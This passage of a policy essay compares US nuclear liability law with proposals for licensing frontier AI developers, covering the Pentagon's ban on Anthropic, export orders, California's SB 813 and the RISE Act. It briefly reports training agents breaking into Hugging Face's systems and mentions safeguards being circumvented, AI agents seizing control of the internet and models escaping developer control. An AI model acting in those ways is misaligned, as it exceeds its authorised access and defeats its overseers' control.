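Congress first reduced the government's share in 1965, when it made each dollar of private insurance above $60 million replace a dollar of public money. A year later it made claims easier to win. Victims of an accident that the Commission declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" would still have to prove their injury, its cost and its cause, but no longer that anyone was at fault.

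The larger change came in 1975, when Congress created retrospective premiums. Unlike an ordinary premium, which is due every year, a retrospective premium is due only after an accident whose costs exceed the private insurance at the site. The owner of every large reactor in the country then has to pay a share.

Each new reactor therefore added to the fund and reduced what the government might owe. The government's share reached zero in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, according to a draft report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021). Hanson chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975. Private insurance covered $160 million of the old $560 million total, and 80 reactors contributing $5 million each would cover the other $400 million. From then on the cap rose with the size of the fund. In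 1988 Congress raised the charge to $63 million per reactor, which brought the cap to about $7 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the present figures. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and each of 95 reactors would owe up to $158 million after an accident:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = $15.5 billion

If that were not enough, reactor owners could have to pay a 5% surcharge, raising each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to $16.3 billion. Any compensation beyond that total would depend on Congress, as in 1957.

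Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the fund could collect about $2.3 billion a year and would need almost seven years to collect the full amount. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill that might bankrupt them, but victims could have to wait for compensation.

Reactors that generate less than 100,000 kilowatts still come under something close to the 1957 scheme. Their owners do not pay retrospective premiums, their liability stops at $560 million, and the government pays whatever their insurance does not cover up to that limit. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77,000 kilowatts each. Under current rules, one insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six. If companies build many small reactors, the government could again be responsible for large amounts of accident compensation.

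### What it has paid, and what it is worth

No accident has exhausted the private insurance at a site, so neither the government's indemnity nor the retrospective premiums have been needed. From 1957 through 2018, the insurers received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in compensation and expenses.

About a seventh of this came from one accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use, which some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total came to about $71 million, of which $29 million was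 expenses, well within the private insurance at the site. The episode showed that the insurers could pay quickly after a modest accident, but it gave little evidence of how the scheme would cope with one that used up the fund.

A scheme that has cost taxpayers almost nothing may still be a subsidy, because a promise to pay has value even if nobody ever calls on it. If an owner had to buy the same protection on the market, it would have to pay for it every year. How much it would have to pay depends on how one prices an accident that has never happened. The figures from 1957 show how far apart the answers can be. The experts consulted for WASH-740 gave their odds, and the insurance pools charged at least $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover on a power reactor. Applying each to the government's promise and to the harm above the cap gives these yearly values per reactor:

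| Way of pricing the risk | Government's promise of $500 million | Worst-case harm above the cap ($6.44 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' lowest odds, 1 in a billion | 50 cents | $6 |
| Experts' highest odds, 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $64,000 |
| Insurers' minimum rate | $500,000 | $6.4 million |

The government's fee for a plant the size of Dresden would have been roughly $24,000 a year. That would have more than covered the cost of the indemnity at the experts' most pessimistic odds, but only about a twentieth of it at the insurers' rate. Neither method is reliable. The experts were guessing, and even a major release would cause the full $7 billion of damage only in the worst conditions. The insurers also had little data, and they had agreed to return much of the premium money after ten years if losses stayed low, which suggests they were charging more than they expected to need.

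Supporters and opponents of the Act often count different things when they argue about the subsidy today. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters say the Act has secured compensation for victims at little cost to the taxpayer. Opponents say it lowers the industry's insurance costs and spares it part of the cost of the worst accidents. Both can be right, because the government no longer insures large reactors and most of the remaining subsidy comes from the cap on liability. People who live near reactors provide that subsidy, since their losses above the cap would go uncompensated.

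Their exposure is smaller than it was in 1957 but still considerable. The most severe accidents that reactor owners have analysed for the NRC would cost between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion outside the plant, according to the draft attached to Hanson's vote. The fund would cover all of the first figure and about 29% of the second. In the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, three reactors released radioactive material and the damage to the public exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports. The limit for an American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, about half of that.

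### The Supreme Court and the extensions

Opponents of a planned reactor challenged the cap in court, and in 1977 a federal court in North Carolina found it unconstitutional for three reasons: its size bore no rational relation to the possible losses, it encouraged owners to be irresponsible, and it took away victims' rights under state law without giving them anything in return. The Supreme Court reversed this decision in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. According to a 1990 law review article, *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, the Court held that the cap did not violate victims' right to due process and suggested that it did not deny them equal protection either.

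The lower court was surely right that the number was arbitrary, given how Ramey chose it. Its third reason was weaker, because victims had gained a guaranteed fund and, after 1966, a way to claim without proving fault. In 1975 Congress had also promised to take whatever action was needed to protect the public if damages from an accident exceeded the cap. That promise has some value, but victims cannot enforce it as they could a judgment against a solvent company.

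Congress meant the Act to last ten years, long enough for insurers to gain experience, but has since extended it five times. The 1988 extension ran to 2002 and the 2005 extension to 2025. In 2021 the NRC recommended only ten more years, partly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065. The expiry date limits only new agreements, so a reactor that already has protection keeps it for as long as it operates.

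The Act's expiry dates gave Congress regular chances to change the terms. Congress used them to shift the cost from taxpayers to the industry, but never to end the cap on liability. By the first renewal, companies had invested on the assumption that the protection would continue, and they still tell Congress that they would not build reactors without it.

### Did the industry need it, and did it make reactors less safe?

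The claim that the indemnity made private nuclear power possible rests mainly on what companies told Congress, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. General Electric's contracts are better evidence, because a clause that lets a supplier stop work is a real disadvantage for its customer. The number of orders is also consistent with that claim, since companies and the government ordered six reactors in the 1950s and 88 in the 1960s.

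Several companies applied for permits and started building before the Act passed. In 1955 Detroit Edison, Westinghouse, Yankee and Consolidated Edison were willing to wait for the insurers to finish their studies. When the first bill failed in 1956, industry representatives assured Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the delay would not hold up their reactors. Strauss said this was because they expected the bill to pass the next year, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done if Congress had refused for good. Most likely, some would have finished their plants, but few would have run them with no protection beyond $60 million of insurance.

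The indemnity was not sufficient to sustain reactor orders, which peaked at 41 in 1973 and then collapsed, although the protection was still in place. The average cost of building a reactor rose from $161 per kilowatt around 1970 to $2,416 in the mid-1980s, and protection from liability could not prevent that increase.

The main charge against the Act is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* cites economic research finding that companies with limited liability accept a higher chance of an accident and choose sites where an accident would do more harm. It gives the example of Indian Point, which had more than 17 million people within fifty miles. But the Commission had issued permits for Indian Point, Dresden and Detroit Edison's plant by the summer of 1956, a year before the Act, and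 utilities wanted sites near cities mainly because carrying electricity over long distances is expensive. The companies may already have been counting on an indemnity, but the sites are weak evidence that it changed their choices.

Owners could also suffer large losses that the Act did not cover. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. A utility that feared losing its plant had good reason to prevent a meltdown, but less reason to pay for measures that would protect only the neighbours once a meltdown had begun, such as a stronger containment building or a remote site. The public depended on the Commission to require those measures.

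Retrospective premiums may have strengthened the incentive for safety a little, because they give every owner a stake in the safety of everyone else's reactors. But the owner of the reactor that fails pays the same share as the others, about 1% of the second layer. Law professor Harold Green proposed making each utility use its own assets to pay for at least $25 million of damage. This would have restored some of the incentive without threatening most utilities with ruin.

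How much the cap weakened a company's incentive to take care also depends on what the company could have paid without it. A utility with $200 million in assets could not pay most of a $7 billion claim, so the part it could not pay would have little effect on its conduct. For such a company the cap changed little, and its victims would have been better off with a fund of $560 million than with a share in a bankruptcy. The cap mattered more for the large manufacturers, which had far more to lose and controlled the design of the reactor.

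The claim that the Act shifted risk to victims is easier to establish because it follows from the terms of the law. The shift was also avoidable. Companies needed assurance that an accident would not bankrupt them, and the unlimited indemnity that the Commission proposed in 1956 would have provided it just as well while compensating every victim in full. The cap protected the federal budget but meant that victims of a major accident might not be fully compensated.

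## Why a company that already has the technology would accept or refuse

The 1954 Act let companies run reactors, which they could not do before, if they accepted certain conditions. An AI licence would put conditions on work that companies already do freely. A power company that declined a reactor licence in 1957 could not run a reactor, but it could go on burning coal as before. A frontier developer that declined a licence today would go on training and selling its models.

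Congress could ban frontier models first and license exceptions afterwards, much as Sanders and Casar propose. That would recreate the position of 1946, when Congress reserved reactors to the government. But no company had a reactor business to lose then, whereas frontier developers have customers, data centres and investors, and they would fight a ban.

### The participation condition

A company's alternative to a deal is what it expects to happen if it refuses the government's offer. The participation condition is the requirement that the company be at least as well off accepting the licence as refusing it. It depends on four quantities:

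- B is the value of the benefits that only licensees get.
- C is the cost of the licence to the company, including delay, compliance, disclosure and lost control over its releases.
- p is the chance that refusing brings harsher treatment.
- L is what the company would lose from that treatment.

Accepting brings the company B and costs it C. Refusing costs it p × L on average. The company therefore accepts if B − C is at least as large as −(p × L), which rearranges to:

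B + p × L ≥ C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the licence would cost a company $5 billion, and that the company sees a one-in-five chance that refusing will lead to treatment costing it $10 billion. The threat is worth $2 billion to the government as a bargaining tool, and the benefits have to cover the rest:

B ≥ $5 billion − (0.2 × $10 billion) = $3 billion

The government could also make a company more willing to accept a licence by lowering what the licence costs it. For example, if a review took thirty days instead of ninety, the company might save more than any grant would give it, and taxpayers would pay only for the extra reviewers.

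The formula treats a one-in-five chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $2 billion. But a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 billion might pay much more than $2 billion to avoid that risk.

A benefit that companies can get without a licence gives them no reason to accept one. Suppose the government offers benefits worth $3 billion, but $2 billion of that is relief from state laws, which Congress gives to every developer. The company gets the $2 billion whether it accepts or refuses, so B is only $1 billion and the offer falls $2 billion short.

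This mistake is easy to make because agencies grant benefits for their own reasons. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither required a licence. To offer such benefits in exchange for accepting one, the government would first have to withhold them from unlicensed companies. That would give companies a reason to accept, but a company that already had a contract would see the change as a threat and might sue.

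### What unlicensed rivals do to the cost

Much of C depends on who else needs a licence. If one company waits for approval while its rivals release their models, some of its customers will switch, but it will lose fewer if the rivals have to wait too. The table splits the example's $5 billion into invented parts and keeps the threat's value at $2 billion throughout.

| Illustrative cost, in $ billions | Only this company takes a licence | All American developers need one | Foreign developers also need one to sell in America |
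|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, staff and disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost control over releases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sales lost to rivals during delays | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total cost (C) | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Smallest sufficient benefit (B) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Foreign rivals still impose some cost even in the last column, because the United States can set terms for selling to Americans but cannot make a Chinese company wait before selling a model in Brazil.

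A voluntary licence is the hardest kind to get developers to accept. If the government offered every American developer benefits worth $2 billion, each would accept knowing that all the others would too, but none would want to go first. A law that binds all of them at once solves this problem, so the government can offer much smaller benefits.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The values of p and L above are invented, but in 2026 the government gave companies some evidence about the real values. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

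On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

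Anthropic faced a similar choice with the Pentagon, although that dispute was about terms of sale rather than a licence. It refused the Pentagon's terms even though it knew that harsh treatment was likely. Its reasons were partly technical, since it did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company may therefore have reasons to refuse a licence beyond the expense of complying with it. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

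The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, and had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban. But the judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

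The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the ban under this law by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced contract terms the government disliked.

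The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

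Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, so the company had to bear the loss for months before any ruling. In September the judges doubted that the ban had done much damage, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. The valuation might have risen further without the ban, but investors evidently did not expect the ban to ruin the company.

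A licensing authority would also find it awkward to use the ban as a threat. If a company refused a licence but sold the Pentagon a model without restrictions, the Pentagon would have little reason to complain of manipulation. But the majority read the law broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether that reading would cover a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. Companies that sell to the government have reason to fear such a reading, whatever the subject of the dispute.

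### The export order and the Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June probably frightened developers more, because it took Anthropic's best models away from all its customers. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

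Commerce withdrew the order after eighteen days, which left the courts little time to rule on it, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. If the two models had been earning $50 million a day, an invented figure, the suspension would have cost about $900 million in sales. Lost sales would have reached the $10 billion in the example after two hundred days.

Commerce did not need to win in court to impose that loss, and other companies could see this. On 26 June another developer previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. It called this a "short-term step". The developer may not have acted out of fear, since the June executive order had already invited companies to cooperate in this way. But it had just watched a rival switch off its best products, and would have found the request hard to refuse.

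The order also harmed the government, because some of the partners it had to exempt run and defend critical infrastructure and needed Mythos 5. A company can expect the government to hesitate before suspending a model that its partners need, which lowers p.

The government never carried out its third threat. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress had most recently extended it through September 2026. Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers in Title I. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

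Whether the Act would have worked against Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale for an existing product. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, it would have been asking for a new product, and the Act does not clearly allow the government to compel a company to make a product it does not normally supply. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs, which sounds closer to retraining.

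Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question, because a company might claim that its choices in training a model are a form of expression. No court has settled this. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February, so nobody has tested the Act in this setting.

Title I would be a poor basis for licensing because it is mainly a way to make companies supply things, and a licensing authority sometimes needs to stop them from doing so. But it carries criminal penalties, so a company given an order would probably obey under protest and then sue. An order would also be politically damaging. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using Title I against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

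### Whether accepting makes a company safe

The participation condition assumes that a company which accepts the licence escapes the threat. Anthropic's experience casts doubt on this. It had passed the government's vetting, and the Pentagon had originally agreed to the restrictions that it later treated as a reason for the ban. If there is a chance q that the government will treat a company harshly even after it accepts, the threat persuades it only to the extent that refusing is more dangerous:

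B + (p − q) × L ≥ C

With the earlier numbers and q = 0.15, the threat is worth only $0.5 billion, so the benefits have to be worth $4.5 billion instead of $3 billion. An administration that punishes companies unpredictably may therefore make licensing more expensive, because companies stop believing that a licence will protect them. A credible promise to leave licensees alone would be worth $1.5 billion to the company in this example and would cost the Treasury nothing, although officials would lose some freedom to act in an emergency.

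Congress is the other source of threats. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised AI systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Two other proposals, one of them from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let people sue developers when AI agents hack into systems. The risk of prison would deter an executive from refusing more than the risk of lost sales. But Trump could veto these bills, so companies probably see little chance of any becoming law before 2029. Investigations are much more likely, because congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic leaders have promised many investigations. A hearing embarrasses a company and produces documents that plaintiffs can use, but it does not take a model off the market.

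### If Congress can simply impose a licence

This bargaining would be unnecessary if Congress had the votes to impose a licence. If the licence were compulsory and the government enforced it, a company that refused would lose the American market. p would then be close to 1 and L would be very large, so the company would comply even if B were zero.

Before such a law passes, though, companies have to decide whether to support the bill or fight it. Suppose a company thinks that if it opposes a deal, Congress will impose the same licence anyway, without any benefits, with probability p. Opposing then costs it p × C on average, and it supports the deal if:

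B ≥ (1 − p) × C

If licensing would cost a company $5 billion and the company sees a 20% chance that Congress will impose it without the company's agreement, the government has to offer $4 billion. If the company puts the chance at 80%, $1 billion is enough. The government can therefore pay less when the majority for licensing is stronger, and a company that expects to lose eventually should bargain early. Waiting would save the government money, but developers would release several more generations of models in the meantime.

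While Congress is divided, an inducement is useful mainly for winning votes. The FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties, shows how the terms can affect support. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it to displace only state laws weaker than the federal rules and to add disclosure and audit duties. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. He may have several reasons, but companies would also have less reason to lobby for the bill if they lost a benefit they had expected from it.

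An agreement can also save time in court. Anthropic filed its challenges to the Pentagon's ban in March and was still litigating in November. A licence that set rules for how companies train their models would invite the First Amendment argument that Rozenshtein describes, and a judge might suspend it while the case continued. A developer that had asked for the licence would be less likely to sue. But its customers and smaller rivals would not have agreed to it and could still sue, as a customer with employees in Canada did over the June export order.

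The value of a company's cooperation is harder to estimate. An authority can demand documents, but it depends on the company's engineers to explain what a model does badly and which tests would reveal it. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent the Pentagon a detailed account of the limits the company proposed, and said those limits came from its knowledge of how these particular models fail. A company that regards the authority as an enemy would have its lawyers write the answers instead of its engineers.

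The threat to relocate deserves less weight. A licence requirement for models sold to Americans would apply to a company wherever it had its headquarters. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, so moving might also require permission, although the Trump administration does not enforce the rule. A government might reasonably offer incentives for new companies to start in the United States, but it has little reason to offer established ones incentives to stay.

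The formula leaves out that offering payment gives every company a reason to exaggerate C, because the government cannot observe it. The reactor companies had the same reason to exaggerate when they told Congress what they needed. The best inducements are therefore worth much more to a company than they cost the public, so even an overgenerous offer does little harm.

### Why some companies ask for regulation

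Anthropic's draft bill shows what one company would like in exchange for accepting limits. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

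The bill would make Commerce go to a judge to suspend a model, and would bar every other department, agency and official from suspending one. It would also override some state laws. If the bill had been in force in June, Commerce apparently could not have suspended Anthropic's models with a letter. The bill would probably not have stopped the Pentagon's ban, which concerned what the government and its contractors buy.

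The bill would thus give the government a narrow power to halt models while protecting the company from broader, improvised ones. That would lower q. The bill fits what Anthropic said after the June order, when it supported a power to block unsafe models under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The government would give up a good deal in exchange, because a judge could act only if a danger were both very large and imminent.

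Fear of what AI could do may also lead a company to support licensing. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down because he feared that AI agents could take control of the entire internet within six to twelve months. A company that shares this fear benefits when its rivals have to be careful, whether or not it takes a licence itself. It can therefore sensibly lobby for a compulsory licence and still refuse an identical voluntary one, which would slow only its own releases.

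Companies also differ in how much they have to fear from the government. The government has issued two orders targeting Anthropic, which would value protection from a third. A developer on good terms with the administration sees less danger in refusing, so it would want more in return for accepting. Congress has to write one set of terms for all developers, so an offer large enough to persuade the most reluctant one would give the others more than they needed.

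## Protection from liability

Reactor companies wanted protection from accident claims before they would run their plants, but AI developers have released their models without it. A government that offered it now would relieve developers of a risk they already accept, so the offer's value depends on how likely victims are to win in court and how much the developer could pay them.

### Suing an AI developer today

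Congress has not written liability rules for AI, so people who sue developers rely mainly on older law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers and technology experts discussed the legal options at a congressional event in October 2026. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury. In a product liability claim, the AI system has to count as a product, and the victim has to show that it was defective or came without adequate warnings. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies for unfair or deceptive business practices.

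If a criminal got round the safeguards on the model that could write attacks on water utilities and caused $10 billion of damage, the developer would blame the criminal. The victims would have to show that the safeguards were unreasonably weak, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The panellists warned that liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open model.

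A developer has fewer others to blame when its own agents cause the harm. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models for other developers. A negligence suit over such an attack would probably depend on whether the developer had isolated its training environment, monitored the agents and responded quickly enough once it knew about the attack.

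The best-known suits so far concern chatbots and teenagers. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. By December 2025, no court had decided liability in any of the chatbot cases, as the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) pointed out. Developers know that courts may treat a chatbot as a product, but they have little idea what a jury would award, and even less idea what would happen after an accident that harmed thousands of people.

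Contracts already protect developers from some claims. One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, objects that such terms push the risk onto small firms that can hardly test the model and are even less able to fix it. But a contract binds only those who sign it. A hospital that never bought the model can still sue its developer, so government protection would matter mainly for claims by third parties.

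*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that major insurers are piloting policies for money lost through chatbot errors. But insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). One reason is that insurers depend on losses not all happening at once, and a flaw in one widely used model could harm all its customers on the same day. The panellists in October added that different companies' models may share the same weaknesses.

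### Who would pay for a $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer has assets of $40 billion and, each year, one chance in 1,000 of causing $100 billion of harm. Suppose also that the victims can prove their case. On average the harm comes to $100 million a year:

$100 billion × 1/1,000 = $100 million

The company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $40 million a year. It is judgment-proof for the remaining $60 billion, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

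The table shows how much each party would pay for the accident under different rules, in billions of dollars. The last column gives the company's average yearly cost in millions, including any insurance premium.

| Rule | Company pays | Insurers pay | Government pays | Victims bear | Company's yearly cost ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Complete safe harbour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
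| Cap of $10 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Cap of $50 billion, no insurance | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Government indemnity above $10 billion | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Cap of $50 billion, fully insured | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | At least 50 |

### The safe harbour that California dropped

California's legislature considered giving AI companies almost complete protection from liability in return for certification, but eventually gave them very little. The bill, SB 813, was originally unrelated to AI, but by March 2025 Senator McNerney had turned it into a scheme for certifying AI.

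The state's Attorney General would choose private certifiers, who would each write their own plan for testing AI systems. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not change it. Developers would not have to apply for a certificate, but if a model had one when the harm occurred, the certificate would be a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

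*Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, gives the example of a company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have recovered damages from the developer or the car company. This protection went well beyond what was needed to persuade a developer to seek certification. It also gave the car company a reason not to look for dangers, because it would lose its defence only if someone could show that it had intended the harm.

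The committee's staff also distrusted the certifiers. Developers would be their customers, so a certifier could win business by lowering its standards. The worst penalty it would face was losing its status as a certifier. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and told the committee that only a handful of organisations were qualified.

Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet. The Chamber objected that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and TechNet wanted the industry to have more say in the standards. Trade groups do not speak for every frontier developer, but their opposition suggests that companies may turn down even very generous protection if they do not trust the body that sets the conditions.

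McNerney agreed to weaken the liability protection. A certificate would now create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with contrary evidence. Deployers and users would get no protection. The presumption would give developers very little, because the victim in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness, and in a claim over a defective product the developer's care is often irrelevant.

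According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed even the presumption when they replaced the private certifiers with a new state commission and "independent verification organizations". They later dropped the commission too. The final act, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not require any company to hire one.

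If a company commissions an audit that follows the standards and somebody later sues the company, section 8898.4(b) makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury can therefore hear about the audit and still find the company liable. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the shield in 2025, had said that companies could already defend themselves by showing that they had followed a good standard. The final act gives developers roughly the defense that the Consumer Attorneys thought they already had, plus some official standards to cite.

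The act gives no reason for removing the liability shield. It was most likely removed because the committee objected that immunity would weaken the incentive for safety, and because the shield lacked supporters. Consumer groups strongly opposed it, and the main business groups had not asked for this version of it.

Without a statute, following a standard helps a company defend itself but does not guarantee that it will avoid liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards can already influence American negligence cases, because courts ask what precautions were reasonable. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found it careless to go without one, since a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer could lose in the same way even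 if it took every precaution that its rivals took.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed a narrower safe harbour in June 2025. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limits, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behaviour, including those users normally cannot see. It may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about the known ways the product can fail.

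Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that gets a dose wrong, and the patient is harmed. The patient could sue the doctor, whose insurer would pay if the doctor had been careless. If the doctor had checked the answer as carefully as a reasonable doctor would and still missed the error, the patient would probably get nothing from the doctor or the insurer. The immunity also covers claims by people who aren't clients, so it could stop a passer-by from suing the developer after an engineer used its product to design an unsafe bridge.

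The developer would still be liable for recklessness and wilful misconduct. It would also have to update its documents within thirty days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it learned on 1 March that the product confused two drugs and still had not updated its documents in April, a patient harmed by the delay could sue.

Lummis said in her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". That is fair, but the bill would require developers only to disclose information, not to get approval, so the public would gain no power to stop a release. Congress could instead offer the same immunity only to licensed developers. That might attract companies that sell to hospitals and law firms, but it would not cover claims arising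 from a criminal's cyberattack, which matter more to a licensing authority.

The bill would have taken effect in December 2025, but Congress did not pass it in time. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless enacted first. Unlike the shield in SB 813, its immunity provision has never faced votes or amendments that could have removed it.

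### What a cap is worth

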